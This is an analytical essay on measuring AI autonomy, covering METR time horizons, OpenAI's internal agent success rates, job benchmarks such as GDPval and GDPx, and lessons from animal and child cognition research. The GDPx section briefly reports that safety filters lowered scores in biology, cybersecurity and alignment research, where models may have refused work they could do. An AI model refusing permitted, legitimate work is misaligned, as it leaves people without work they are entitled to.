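The ARC-AGI games are short, and the player can see when a level is finished. A system that works alone on a real project has to keep going for days and judge its own results. The best-known measure of progress towards such work is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. At a 50% success rate, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Horizons are much shorter on the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give their AI agents.

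### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models, and no single benchmark covered that range. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which experts can make progress for eight hours. METR ranks all the tasks by how long they take people, assuming that a task that takes an hour is harder than one that takes a minute.

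A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \log_2(t/h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Other horizons come from the same curve. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success is 80%, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

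On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the slope has to satisfy

$$\beta \log_2\left(\frac{289}{27}\right) = \ln 4, \qquad \beta = \frac{1.386}{3.42} \approx 0.41$$

With this slope, doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate:

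| Success rate | Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last figure shows how far a 50% horizon is from reliable work, but it is too uncertain to take literally. The forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR reported a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. The same calculation gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, four times as long as that of Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.5 is the better model. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve this far from its middle. If Opus 4.5 instead had a constant chance of failing in every minute of work, its 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

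A constant chance of failure over time would also imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, well above the 27 minutes METR found. The added time on longer tasks therefore doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's failures. The model fails some short tasks and completes some very long ones, so a task's length is a fairly poor guide to whether the model will succeed.

### The trend and the limits of the tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows the 50% horizons of four of these models in minutes, with METR's uncertainty intervals in brackets.

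| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The revised tasks lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made the trend steeper. Since 2024, the horizon had doubled every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the revised ones. Since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days on both sets. An 89-day doubling time means 17-fold growth in a year and a 196-day one less than fourfold, so a forecast depends heavily on which years it extrapolates from. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about tenfold a year, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes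 up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. A model's time horizon is well defined only if it fails many of the longer tasks, and by early 2026 the best models failed too few of them. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

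In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report published in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

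Results were different on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and staff opinion is less objective than a test result. But METR designs evaluations as a normal part of its work, so the models' failure to design useful ones matters more than a low score on an artificial puzzle would.

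METR has also tried measuring money instead of time. Its expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person buy the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed. Six AI models, given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster. METR considers the cost of the human work very uncertain, and newer models may do much better. Still, the trial fits METR's earlier finding that agents beat people on small, cheap problems but fall behind as problems get harder and budgets grow.

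### What happens inside AI companies

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026)). In the same release, OpenAI reported that a human had to step in more than half the time on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. The two claims are compatible because the announcement described work done under human direction.

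OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often agents finished tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates are enough for a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizons. Take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, and draw METR's curve through the two rates for each month:

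| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Small changes in the data would greatly change the 80% figures, because they come from extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to measure the two rates. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, and its doubling time would have been under 8 months.

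#### Naam's comparison

The 16 minutes matches Naam's figure for OpenAI, but he used a different method. He adjusted the horizon in OpenAI's data upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. His figure of 9 minutes for Google comes from a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

He compares these with the METR horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The predicted horizons are about 9 hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times too long, and about 6 hours for Google, which is 41 times too long.

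Naam is probably right that uncertainty about bad tasks doesn't overturn his conclusion. If a tenth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents would have completed about 51% of the remaining two-to-four-hour tasks and 39% of the longer ones, and the rough estimate above would rise from 16 to 26 minutes. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise only to 44 minutes. It is less clear that he should remove ambiguous tasks when measuring how well agents work alone, since a person who works alone has to cope with ambiguity.

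His factor of 33 is also uncertain because the 9 hours is a projection from another index, not a METR measurement. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than that. OpenAI's October models are newer than Mythos Preview and may well have longer benchmark horizons, so the true factor could be between 15 and 33, or even higher.

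The kind of work makes as much difference as its length. Without help, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. On the October curve, a task would have to be about 40 times longer for the success rate to fall that much. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter on average, which would explain some of the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

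#### Useful without being autonomous

OpenAI's researchers value agents far more than one might expect from these success rates. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a task takes a researcher $t$ minutes, an agent completes it with probability $p$, and checking the result takes $c$ minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task herself. Delegating saves her time on average when

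$$c + (1-p)\,t < t, \qquad \text{that is, when } c < p\,t$$

If a task would take her three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating saves her time on average if she can check the result in less than 83 minutes. If checking takes 20 minutes, she spends an average of 117 minutes instead of 180, and she can start several agents at once. If checking takes two hours, doing the task herself is faster on average. TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work may contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, so in some areas checking could easily take that long.

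Agents can therefore speed up research a good deal while people still direct it. In the September data, researchers rarely used them for high-level planning. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. They said they developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for much longer. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

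### Tests of whole jobs

AI research is an unusual job, and outsiders can't check the companies' data. Three public benchmarks try to measure paid work more broadly.

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts then compared the AI's result with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

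A month after GDPval, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many projects involve images, video or 3D models, so the low scores partly reflect trouble with those formats rather than with working unsupervised.

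Two tests of professional work from the same autumn produced top scores of 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on freelance projects, which shows how much the result depends on what counts as a job. Each GDPval task requires one document or file and comes with everything the model needs. Freelance projects can take days and fail because of one unusable file.

GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, tests models without the help they get in GDPval. According to Under30CEO, its tasks span eleven fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, and each is set in a simulated workplace with a default limit of eight hours. In one finance task, a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts among about 2,000 files, as a junior employee would. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest overall, with 12%. Nearly every model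 scored zero in both finance and law.

All eleven fields count equally, so if Opus 5.5 was one of the models that scored zero in two fields, it averaged about 15% on the other nine. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research, where a model may have refused work it could do. The score counts only whole tasks completed, so a system that did most of the snack company deal correctly but made one serious error could still score zero on it. This is a harsh way to measure usefulness, but a reasonable way to measure whether a system can work unsupervised.

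The 12% score is good evidence that leading models in November 2026 couldn't do most of these jobs alone. It is weak evidence about what models will be able to do in November 2027, because it is a first score on a new test, and scores on other benchmarks have often risen very quickly after the first results.

### Why agents do worse on real tasks

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. Experts who know the code may finish a task in only a tenth of the time it has on METR's scale, so a task that takes 30 minutes at OpenAI may count as five hours for METR. If the full factor of ten applied, Naam's figures of 33 and 41 would fall to about 3 and 4. This part of the gap isn't a failure of the agent, but it matters to an employer, who would compare the agent with the expert.

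Missing context is probably the next largest cause. A benchmark task is self-contained, but much of the work in a real task is finding out which file is current, what a colleague has already tried and why the obvious solution won't work. GDPx measures some of this directly. Companies are already providing better access to files and messages, which should help, but it won't supply knowledge that nobody has written down.

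The goal of real work can also be unclear. Lee points out that people sometimes don't know what needs doing, change their goals during a project, and may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. Even on GDPval, where the tasks had clear instructions, the experts who graded a subset agreed with one another only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO. It is hard for an agent to learn to meet a standard when the people applying it disagree about what it is.

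Finally, as Benson-Tilsen argues, benchmarks mostly test the kinds of easily graded tasks that training has focused on. METR's results on judgement fit this explanation, and OpenAI's breakdown partly fits it. It doesn't explain everything, because code for running models is fairly easy to test but was still among the agents' weakest areas.

### Whether growth will close the gap

Suppose the real tasks that agents can complete are always 33 times shorter than the benchmark predicts. Closing that gap takes about five doublings ($\log_2 33 \approx 5.0$). If the horizon doubles every four months, performance on real work is only 20 months behind, and by mid-2028 agents will do at work what the benchmark predicts they can do today.

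If horizons on real tasks grow more slowly than on benchmarks, the gap widens instead. With doubling times of $d_b$ on the benchmark and $d_r$ on real tasks, the gap itself doubles every

$$\frac{1}{1/d_b - 1/d_r}\ \text{months}$$

If the doubling time is four months on the benchmark and five months on real tasks, the gap between them takes 20 months to double, which is slow enough to ignore for most purposes. If the doubling time on real tasks is 19 months instead, the gap doubles every five months.

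The next table shows when agents would complete a month of work, or 160 hours, at an 80% success rate. The starting point is an 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October 2026, which would have to double about 9.2 times.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Month-long tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Recent benchmark trend | November 2029 |
| 5 months | OpenAI's tasks at 50% success | August 2030 |
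| 8 months | OpenAI's tasks at 80%, with one October rate two points lower | December 2032 |
| 19 months | OpenAI's tasks at 80% success | May 2041 |

Naam thinks the gap is widening quickly, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The rough estimate from OpenAI's rates supports his view at the 80% horizon, but there is little support for it at the 50% horizon. OpenAI also warns that some of its improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. True growth is slower than it looks if researchers have learned to choose tasks that suit the agents, and faster if they have started delegating more ambitious ones.

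METR's results are a reason not to infer much from a few months of slow growth in the 80% horizon. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon went from 25 to 27 minutes. Commenters on tdo's post were already citing the 25 minutes as evidence against fast growth. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours at 80%. METR's change of tasks may explain some of this ninefold increase, but surely not all of it.

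The causes of the gap are also likely to affect it differently over time. Experts' familiarity with their own code should have a roughly constant effect, and better tools may shrink the part due to missing context. The part due to training on gradable tasks could well grow, since that training keeps improving models specifically at those tasks.

New data could narrow the range fairly soon. OpenAI's 80% horizon should be about 37 minutes by April 2027 if it doubles every five months, and about 20 minutes if it doubles every 19 months. Results on short tasks, which OpenAI's agents attempt constantly, would show which rate is right better than another record on tasks that take days.

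## What experiments on animal cognition can show about AI

When an AI agent does well on a benchmark and then fails at similar work, it may never have had the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Psychologists who study animals have the same problem, because they can't ask an animal how it found the right answer. In their field, comparative cognition, researchers have spent more than a century learning to tell an ability from something that only looks like one. AI researchers can borrow their methods, and a few have also tested AI systems with versions of their experiments.

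### Clever Hans

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans was famous for answering questions by tapping his hoof. He seemed able to add, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. He could do this even when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away, so a trick seemed unlikely, and an official investigation concluded that his abilities were real.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst checked whether Hans was getting the answers from the people who asked the questions. He ran each test in two ways, once with a questioner who knew the answer and once with one who didn't. For addition, two men each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so neither of them knew the sum. These are some of the results that Pfungst reports in *Clever Hans*:

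| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 correct | 8% of 49 correct |
| Finding a named word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | Always correct | Never correct |

Hans the horse answered 98% of questions correctly when the questioner knew the number. That score was about equally likely whether he could read numbers or was following the questioner, so it was no evidence for either explanation, and more correct answers of the same kind wouldn't have helped. When the questioner didn't know the number, Hans scored 8%. A horse that could read would have done much better, so he must have been following the questioner.

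However, a control can fail to keep the answers from the subject. When Pfungst tested Hans on the days of the week for various dates, Hans got 4 of 14 right although the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper, who was standing nearby, knew those four. Benchmark contamination works in much the same way, since the answers reach the system by a route the testers overlooked.

Pfungst then used blinders to test whether Hans needed to see the questioner. With large blinders, Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. Von Osten had first insisted on smaller blinders, which Hans could sometimes peer around. With these, Hans got 24% right in the 25 tests where he clearly couldn't see the questioner and 72% in the 39 where it was unclear whether he could. Anyone who counted the unclear cases as "couldn't see" would have found that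 Hans was right 53% of the time without seeing the questioner, and concluded that he didn't need to. Several observers made this mistake, and a newspaper reported that Hans still answered correctly in blinders.

The cues were slight movements. Questioners leaned forward after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up when Hans reached the right number, which stopped it. Once Pfungst knew these movements, he could get Hans to tap any number by making them on purpose. Later accounts, such as *The “Clever Hans Phenomenon” revisited* (Samhita and Gross, 2013), place the cue in the questioner's face.

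Von Osten sincerely believed that Hans could hear him silently thinking the question, and he had an experiment that seemed to confirm it. Hans failed 19 of 20 times when von Osten thought he had blocked the sound, and succeeded 28 of 28 times when he thought some could get through. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans sometimes answered correctly even with the sound supposedly blocked. Von Osten had probably been moving in ways that fitted his theory, so an honest experimenter can accidentally produce the result he expects.

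### Ruling out other explanations

Comparative psychologists now try to list every way an animal could pass a test without having the ability being tested, and then design a control for each. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI researchers should do the same, and give several examples.

In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and had to pick the matching one from several choices. They were right more than 90% of the time, which suggested that they understood matching, but further tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to pick in which situation. Another study tested whether macaques could tell how many shapes were in an image. A macaque could have relied on the total coloured area instead or, when the researchers held that constant, on the size of each shape. The researchers used seven sets of images to exclude such shortcuts.

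A transfer test checks whether an animal still succeeds at a task with new material. Pigeons trained on a matching task with only 24 pictures memorised the answers, but those trained with up to 768 learned the general rule and could apply it to new pictures.

An animal's pattern of errors can also rule out an explanation for its success. In *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)*, baboons chose between two amounts of food, and their accuracy depended on the ratio between the amounts. The experimenters knew the exact numbers, so if the baboons had been relying on cues from the experimenters, as Hans did with his questioners, close amounts should have been no harder to tell apart than distant ones.

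Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many animal studies are still published without proper controls for cues from the experimenter. *Garrano Horses Perceive Letters of the Alphabet on a Touchscreen System* is a recent study with a good design. The experimenter couldn't see the screen, a computer chose the side on which each letter appeared, and the horses had to pass a transfer test.

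When controls leave several possible explanations, many researchers apply Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain its behaviour. For AI, it isn't obvious which explanations count as lower. A pigeon has trouble memorising answers for 768 pictures, so it is more likely to learn the general rule when trained on that many. A language model can memorise vastly more, so memorisation remains a plausible explanation for its success even on tests that would rule out memorisation in a pigeon.

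Melanie Mitchell turned this tradition into six principles for AI research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

1. Watch for the habit of seeing human qualities in animals and machines. A monkey that appears to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and run controls for other explanations.
3. Vary the test items to see whether the ability holds up.
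4. Ask how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and take negative results seriously.

She thinks the second may be the most important, and says that AI researchers largely ignore it. As an example of the sixth, she mentions that GPT-4 made more errors when the correct answer was an unlikely string of words, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. These errors showed an effect of its training to predict text that its overall accuracy would have hidden.

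### A test that wasps pass

Transitive inference is working out that A is bigger than C from knowing that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. Popular Science's *Humans and animals can both think logically* reports that most animals tested on it, from primates to insects, do well.

Animals can't read "bigger than", so they learn each pair by trial and error. In a version with seven items, the animal learns that A is correct when it appears with B, B is correct when it appears with C, and so on up to F and G. It then sees a new pair, such as B and F. Researchers avoid A and G in the final test because A was always correct and G never was, so an animal could get those pairs right just by remembering which item was always or never correct.

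Rane and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o both kinds of test. In the first, the prompt stated the order of neighbouring items and then asked about other pairs. The items were animal names in order of size, animal names in reverse order (as if a mouse were bigger than a horse), or random strings of characters. In the second, the model saw pairs of unrelated words and learned only whether each choice was correct. It trained on each of the six neighbouring pairs ten times, which was plenty, since it had usually learned a pair after three to five attempts. The version of *Position* that they submitted for review gives these results:

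| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple questions with three or four letters | 100% |
| Animals in order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Unrelated words, learned by trial and error | 40% |

Guessing would give about 50%, and Rane and colleagues treat the 40% as chance performance. They conclude that GPT-4o had no general ability for transitive inference, because its success depended so much on the words in the prompt.

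The 78% result supports them. If the model had relied only on the stated order, putting the animals in the wrong order shouldn't have mattered. Its knowledge of real animals apparently interfered.

The 40% is harder to interpret. Nothing in the training shows that the words have an order. The feedback would be the same if the correct choices formed a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and then nobody could infer the answer for B and F. GPT-4o may have failed to guess that there was an order, rather than failed to reason about one. When the prompt stated the order of random strings, GPT-4o was right 92% of the time.

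Animals may also pass without reasoning. Suppose a wasp gives each item a value, $v$, and always picks the one with the higher value. To get all six training pairs right, it needs

$$v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(D) > v(E) > v(F) > v(G)$$

The wasp will then prefer B to F because B's value is higher, without having to think about how B and F are related. Allen (2006) describes a long dispute between researchers who take such results as proof of reasoning and those who explain them by simple conditioning of this sort. By Morgan's canon, we should accept the second explanation unless further tests rule it out.

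GPT-4o learned all the training pairs and still failed the new pairs, so it can't have used a single scale of values. It may have memorized each pair separately. The model does differ from a wasp in this way, but that doesn't show that wasps are better at logic. The study tested only one model, from 2024. A reasoning model could write down the pairs and infer that they form a chain, so the result may well be out of date.

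### The opposite mistake

Researchers can also miss an ability that is there. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists. In one test for dogs, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, so early studies concluded that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. The container turned out to be distracting them. Dogs do seem to have object permanence on several other tests.

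The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers who compare people with machines should match the conditions, as good studies of different species do. In tests of grammar, people had done better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as people or better.

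Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, name two biases that lead people to underrate AI. The first, "auxiliary oversight", is to take any failure as proof that the system lacks the ability, when an unrelated obstacle may have caused the failure. They apply this to Lewis and Mitchell's altered alphabets, where the obstacle may have been counting letters. Language models of the time counted letters badly unless they could run code, whereas people could look back at the alphabet.

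The second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to deny that a system has an ability because it works differently from a person. If a model has learned a method of addition that works for any numbers, it can add, even if no human adds that way. A model that only looked up memorised sums couldn't add, because it would fail on new ones. On this view, the chimpanzees' 17 rules fell short because they covered only familiar pictures, and a chimpanzee with a strange method that worked for any picture would have understood matching well enough.

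A defender of AI could cite auxiliary oversight to excuse any failure, much as a sceptic can cite the missing update to dismiss any success. Removing the supposed obstacle and testing again can show whether it caused the failure. Lampinen did this and the models improved, so his explanation is credible.

When an AI fails at a task, whether the cause is a missing ability or a poor tool matters for predicting how soon AI could do the job, because companies can often fix a tool quickly. The cause doesn't matter to an employer who needs the work done today.

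### Language models in an animal laboratory

The Animal-AI Environment, first released in 2019, lets researchers run animal cognition experiments on machines. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a virtual laboratory. A player moves around a three-dimensional arena with walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes, and tries to collect rewards before time runs out. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and some other objects reduce the score or end the attempt.

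The environment's makers held a competition that drew more than 60 entries, mostly systems trained by reinforcement learning. Entrants could practise in the arena but couldn't see the tasks in advance. The competition had 900 tasks (300 tests in three versions each), in ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty. The first three levels involve finding food, choosing the better of several rewards and getting around obstacles. Level 8 tests memory for hidden objects, and level 10 involves using tools.

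In a separate study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 played 40 of the tasks, four from each level. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please*, gave the same 40 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and compared them with the children and the ten best competition entries:

| Tasks | Language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Finding food and choosing rewards (levels 1 and 2) | Passed some | Clearly worse than the children |
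| Getting around obstacles (level 3) | Passed few | Similar to the competition entries, worse than the children |
| Hidden objects (level 8) | Passed occasionally | Similar to the competition entries, worse than the children |
| Using tools (level 10) | Close to zero | Similar to the competition entries, some overlap with the children |

The language models did not beat the competition entries on any level. A second experiment used only the first three levels and included a worked example with pictures in the prompt. GPT-4o improved on levels 2 and 3, reaching the lower part of the children's range on level 3. Gemini got worse on the same two levels, and Claude's results were mixed.

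Each model had only 12 attempts per level, three at each of four tasks. A model with a true success rate of 22% would still fail all 12 about 5% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result, so a model could score zero and still have considerable ability.

The children and the models worked under very different conditions. Children saw a moving picture and could react at any moment. A model wrote a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and received one still image only after the script had run, so it could turn past a reward without seeing it. It was limited to 30 scripts per task and started each task with no memory of the others, while the children could learn as they went. However, the models' instructions included expert tips on distances and obstacles.

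Mecattaf and colleagues mention most of these problems themselves. They reasonably think the models may lack some of children's physical common sense, but the results can't show how much of the gap came from the controls. An easy test would be to have children play with scripts and still images. If the children also struggled, the controls would largely explain the original gap.

#### Rodent mazes as text

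All three models are from 2024, and newer ones have since taken a similar test. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turns nine classic rodent experiments into small maps made of text characters. The experiments include mazes, a box with levers and a chamber where the animal must move to avoid a shock. The model is not told the goal and has to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38.0% for a program that moved at random.

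This result does not show that the model is smarter than a rat. Bugaud gave the model ten attempts with each of three map formats and counted only the best format for each experiment, which raises scores through luck alone. A model with a true success rate of 70% in every format would be expected to score about 82%. Using only the standard map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, close to the rodent figure.

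No rodents ran these mazes, either. Bugaud estimated the 78.9% from published learning curves and calls the rodent figures approximate. Those figures describe animals at the end of several training sessions, whereas the models had no earlier sessions, so in this respect the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage.

The most serious problem is with the text version of the Morris water maze. In the original, a rat swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the water, and later has to remember where the platform was. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol, so a simple program that reads the map and finds the shortest route succeeds every time without any memory. The text version therefore doesn't require the memory that the original was designed to test.

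Scores varied widely between tasks, which the average does not show. In the radial arm maze, an animal has to collect food from several arms without going back to ones it has already visited. The open models that Bugaud tested succeeded at most 10% of the time, rodents about 70%, and Opus 4.7 100%. On the shock-avoidance task, most of the leading models scored only 10–40%, while rats reach about 70% and a simple learning program that failed every spatial maze scored 100%. Karpathy expects this uneven pattern of abilities in language models.

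### Which comparisons are informative

Comparing an AI system with an animal is informative if both face the same task, with the same information and a similar chance to learn, and if researchers have ruled out easier ways to succeed. The comparison between children and the Animal-AI competition entries comes closest to meeting these conditions, because both could act at every moment and neither had seen the tasks, although the entries had trained in the arena for much longer. The language models faced the same tasks as the children but had less information and cruder controls. The text version of the water maze is a different task from the original.

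LeCun's cat and Sutton's squirrel are figures of speech by this standard, since neither man gave an animal and an AI system the same problem. They could still be right about what AI lacks, but their examples don't measure how much it lacks. Similarly, a model's higher average on CheeseBench doesn't necessarily mean that it has overtaken the rat.

Suppose a new system, with the same view and controls as a child, passed all 900 Animal-AI tasks and also new ones that its developers had never seen. The new tasks would be needed because the 900 have been public for years, along with hundreds of thousands of practice tasks. Such a system could find its way around, remember hidden objects and use simple tools in an unfamiliar layout. That would be strong evidence against the claim that AI lacks an animal's basic physical understanding, at least in a simulated world.

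Passing animal-cognition tests would be weaker evidence of autonomy. The system would have shown that it can gather information and correct its mistakes, which autonomy requires, but only in short attempts with a clear reward. A system that passed 99% of one-minute tasks would finish an eight-hour day successfully less than 1% of the time ($0.99^{480} \approx 0.8\%$) if every minute carried an independent 1% risk of a mistake it couldn't recover from. Neither animals nor people at work get a fresh start after every attempt. Researchers could test autonomy more directly by leaving a system in one arena for weeks without resetting it, while moving the food and changing the rules without warning.

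## What the milestones of child development can show about AI

Babies, like horses, can't explain their answers, so psychologists who study infants use similar controls. They also track developmental milestones, which are abilities that most children acquire by a known age. For example, most children understand by about age four that someone else can believe something false. Several research groups have given AI models tests based on these milestones. The models easily pass some tests that three-year-olds fail, but they do badly on picture puzzles that six-year-olds can solve.

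### Why one milestone predicts others

Children reach milestones in a fairly stable order, so one achievement is good evidence of others. In an invented example, half the children in a group are two years old and half are five. Among the two-year-olds, 5% pass a false-belief test and 10% can count ten blocks. Among the five-year-olds, 85% pass the test and 95% can count the blocks. A child picked at random has a 53% chance of being able to count them. If she passes the false-belief test, she is very probably five (94%), and her chance of being able to count the blocks rises to 90%. This is true even if understanding beliefs doesn't help children count, because passing the test is evidence of her age.

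Some abilities also build on others. A child won't search for a hidden toy until she understands that it still exists.

A language model has no developmental age. It learns mostly from text by adults, who write a lot about contract law but rarely mention that a cup still exists after someone shuts the cupboard. A model may therefore have the least training text about the things children learn first. If so, passing a late milestone is little evidence that it has the earlier abilities, and comparing AI to a schoolchild moving up through the years is misleading for the same reason. Failing an early milestone also tells us less about a model than about a child. A five-year-old who couldn't follow a line with her eyes would probably have other problems, but a model that can't do it may still be excellent at law.

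In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) turned 19 classic experiments on children into multiple-choice questions, 11 per experiment. Two small language models answered them, one trained on ten times as much child-oriented text as the other. The model trained on more text did better on physical cause and effect (100% against 64%) but worse on conservation of number (55% against 100%), the understanding that moving objects around doesn't change how many there are. Some of these differences are probably chance, since there were so few questions, but the models don't seem to develop these abilities on the same timetable as children.

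### Core knowledge

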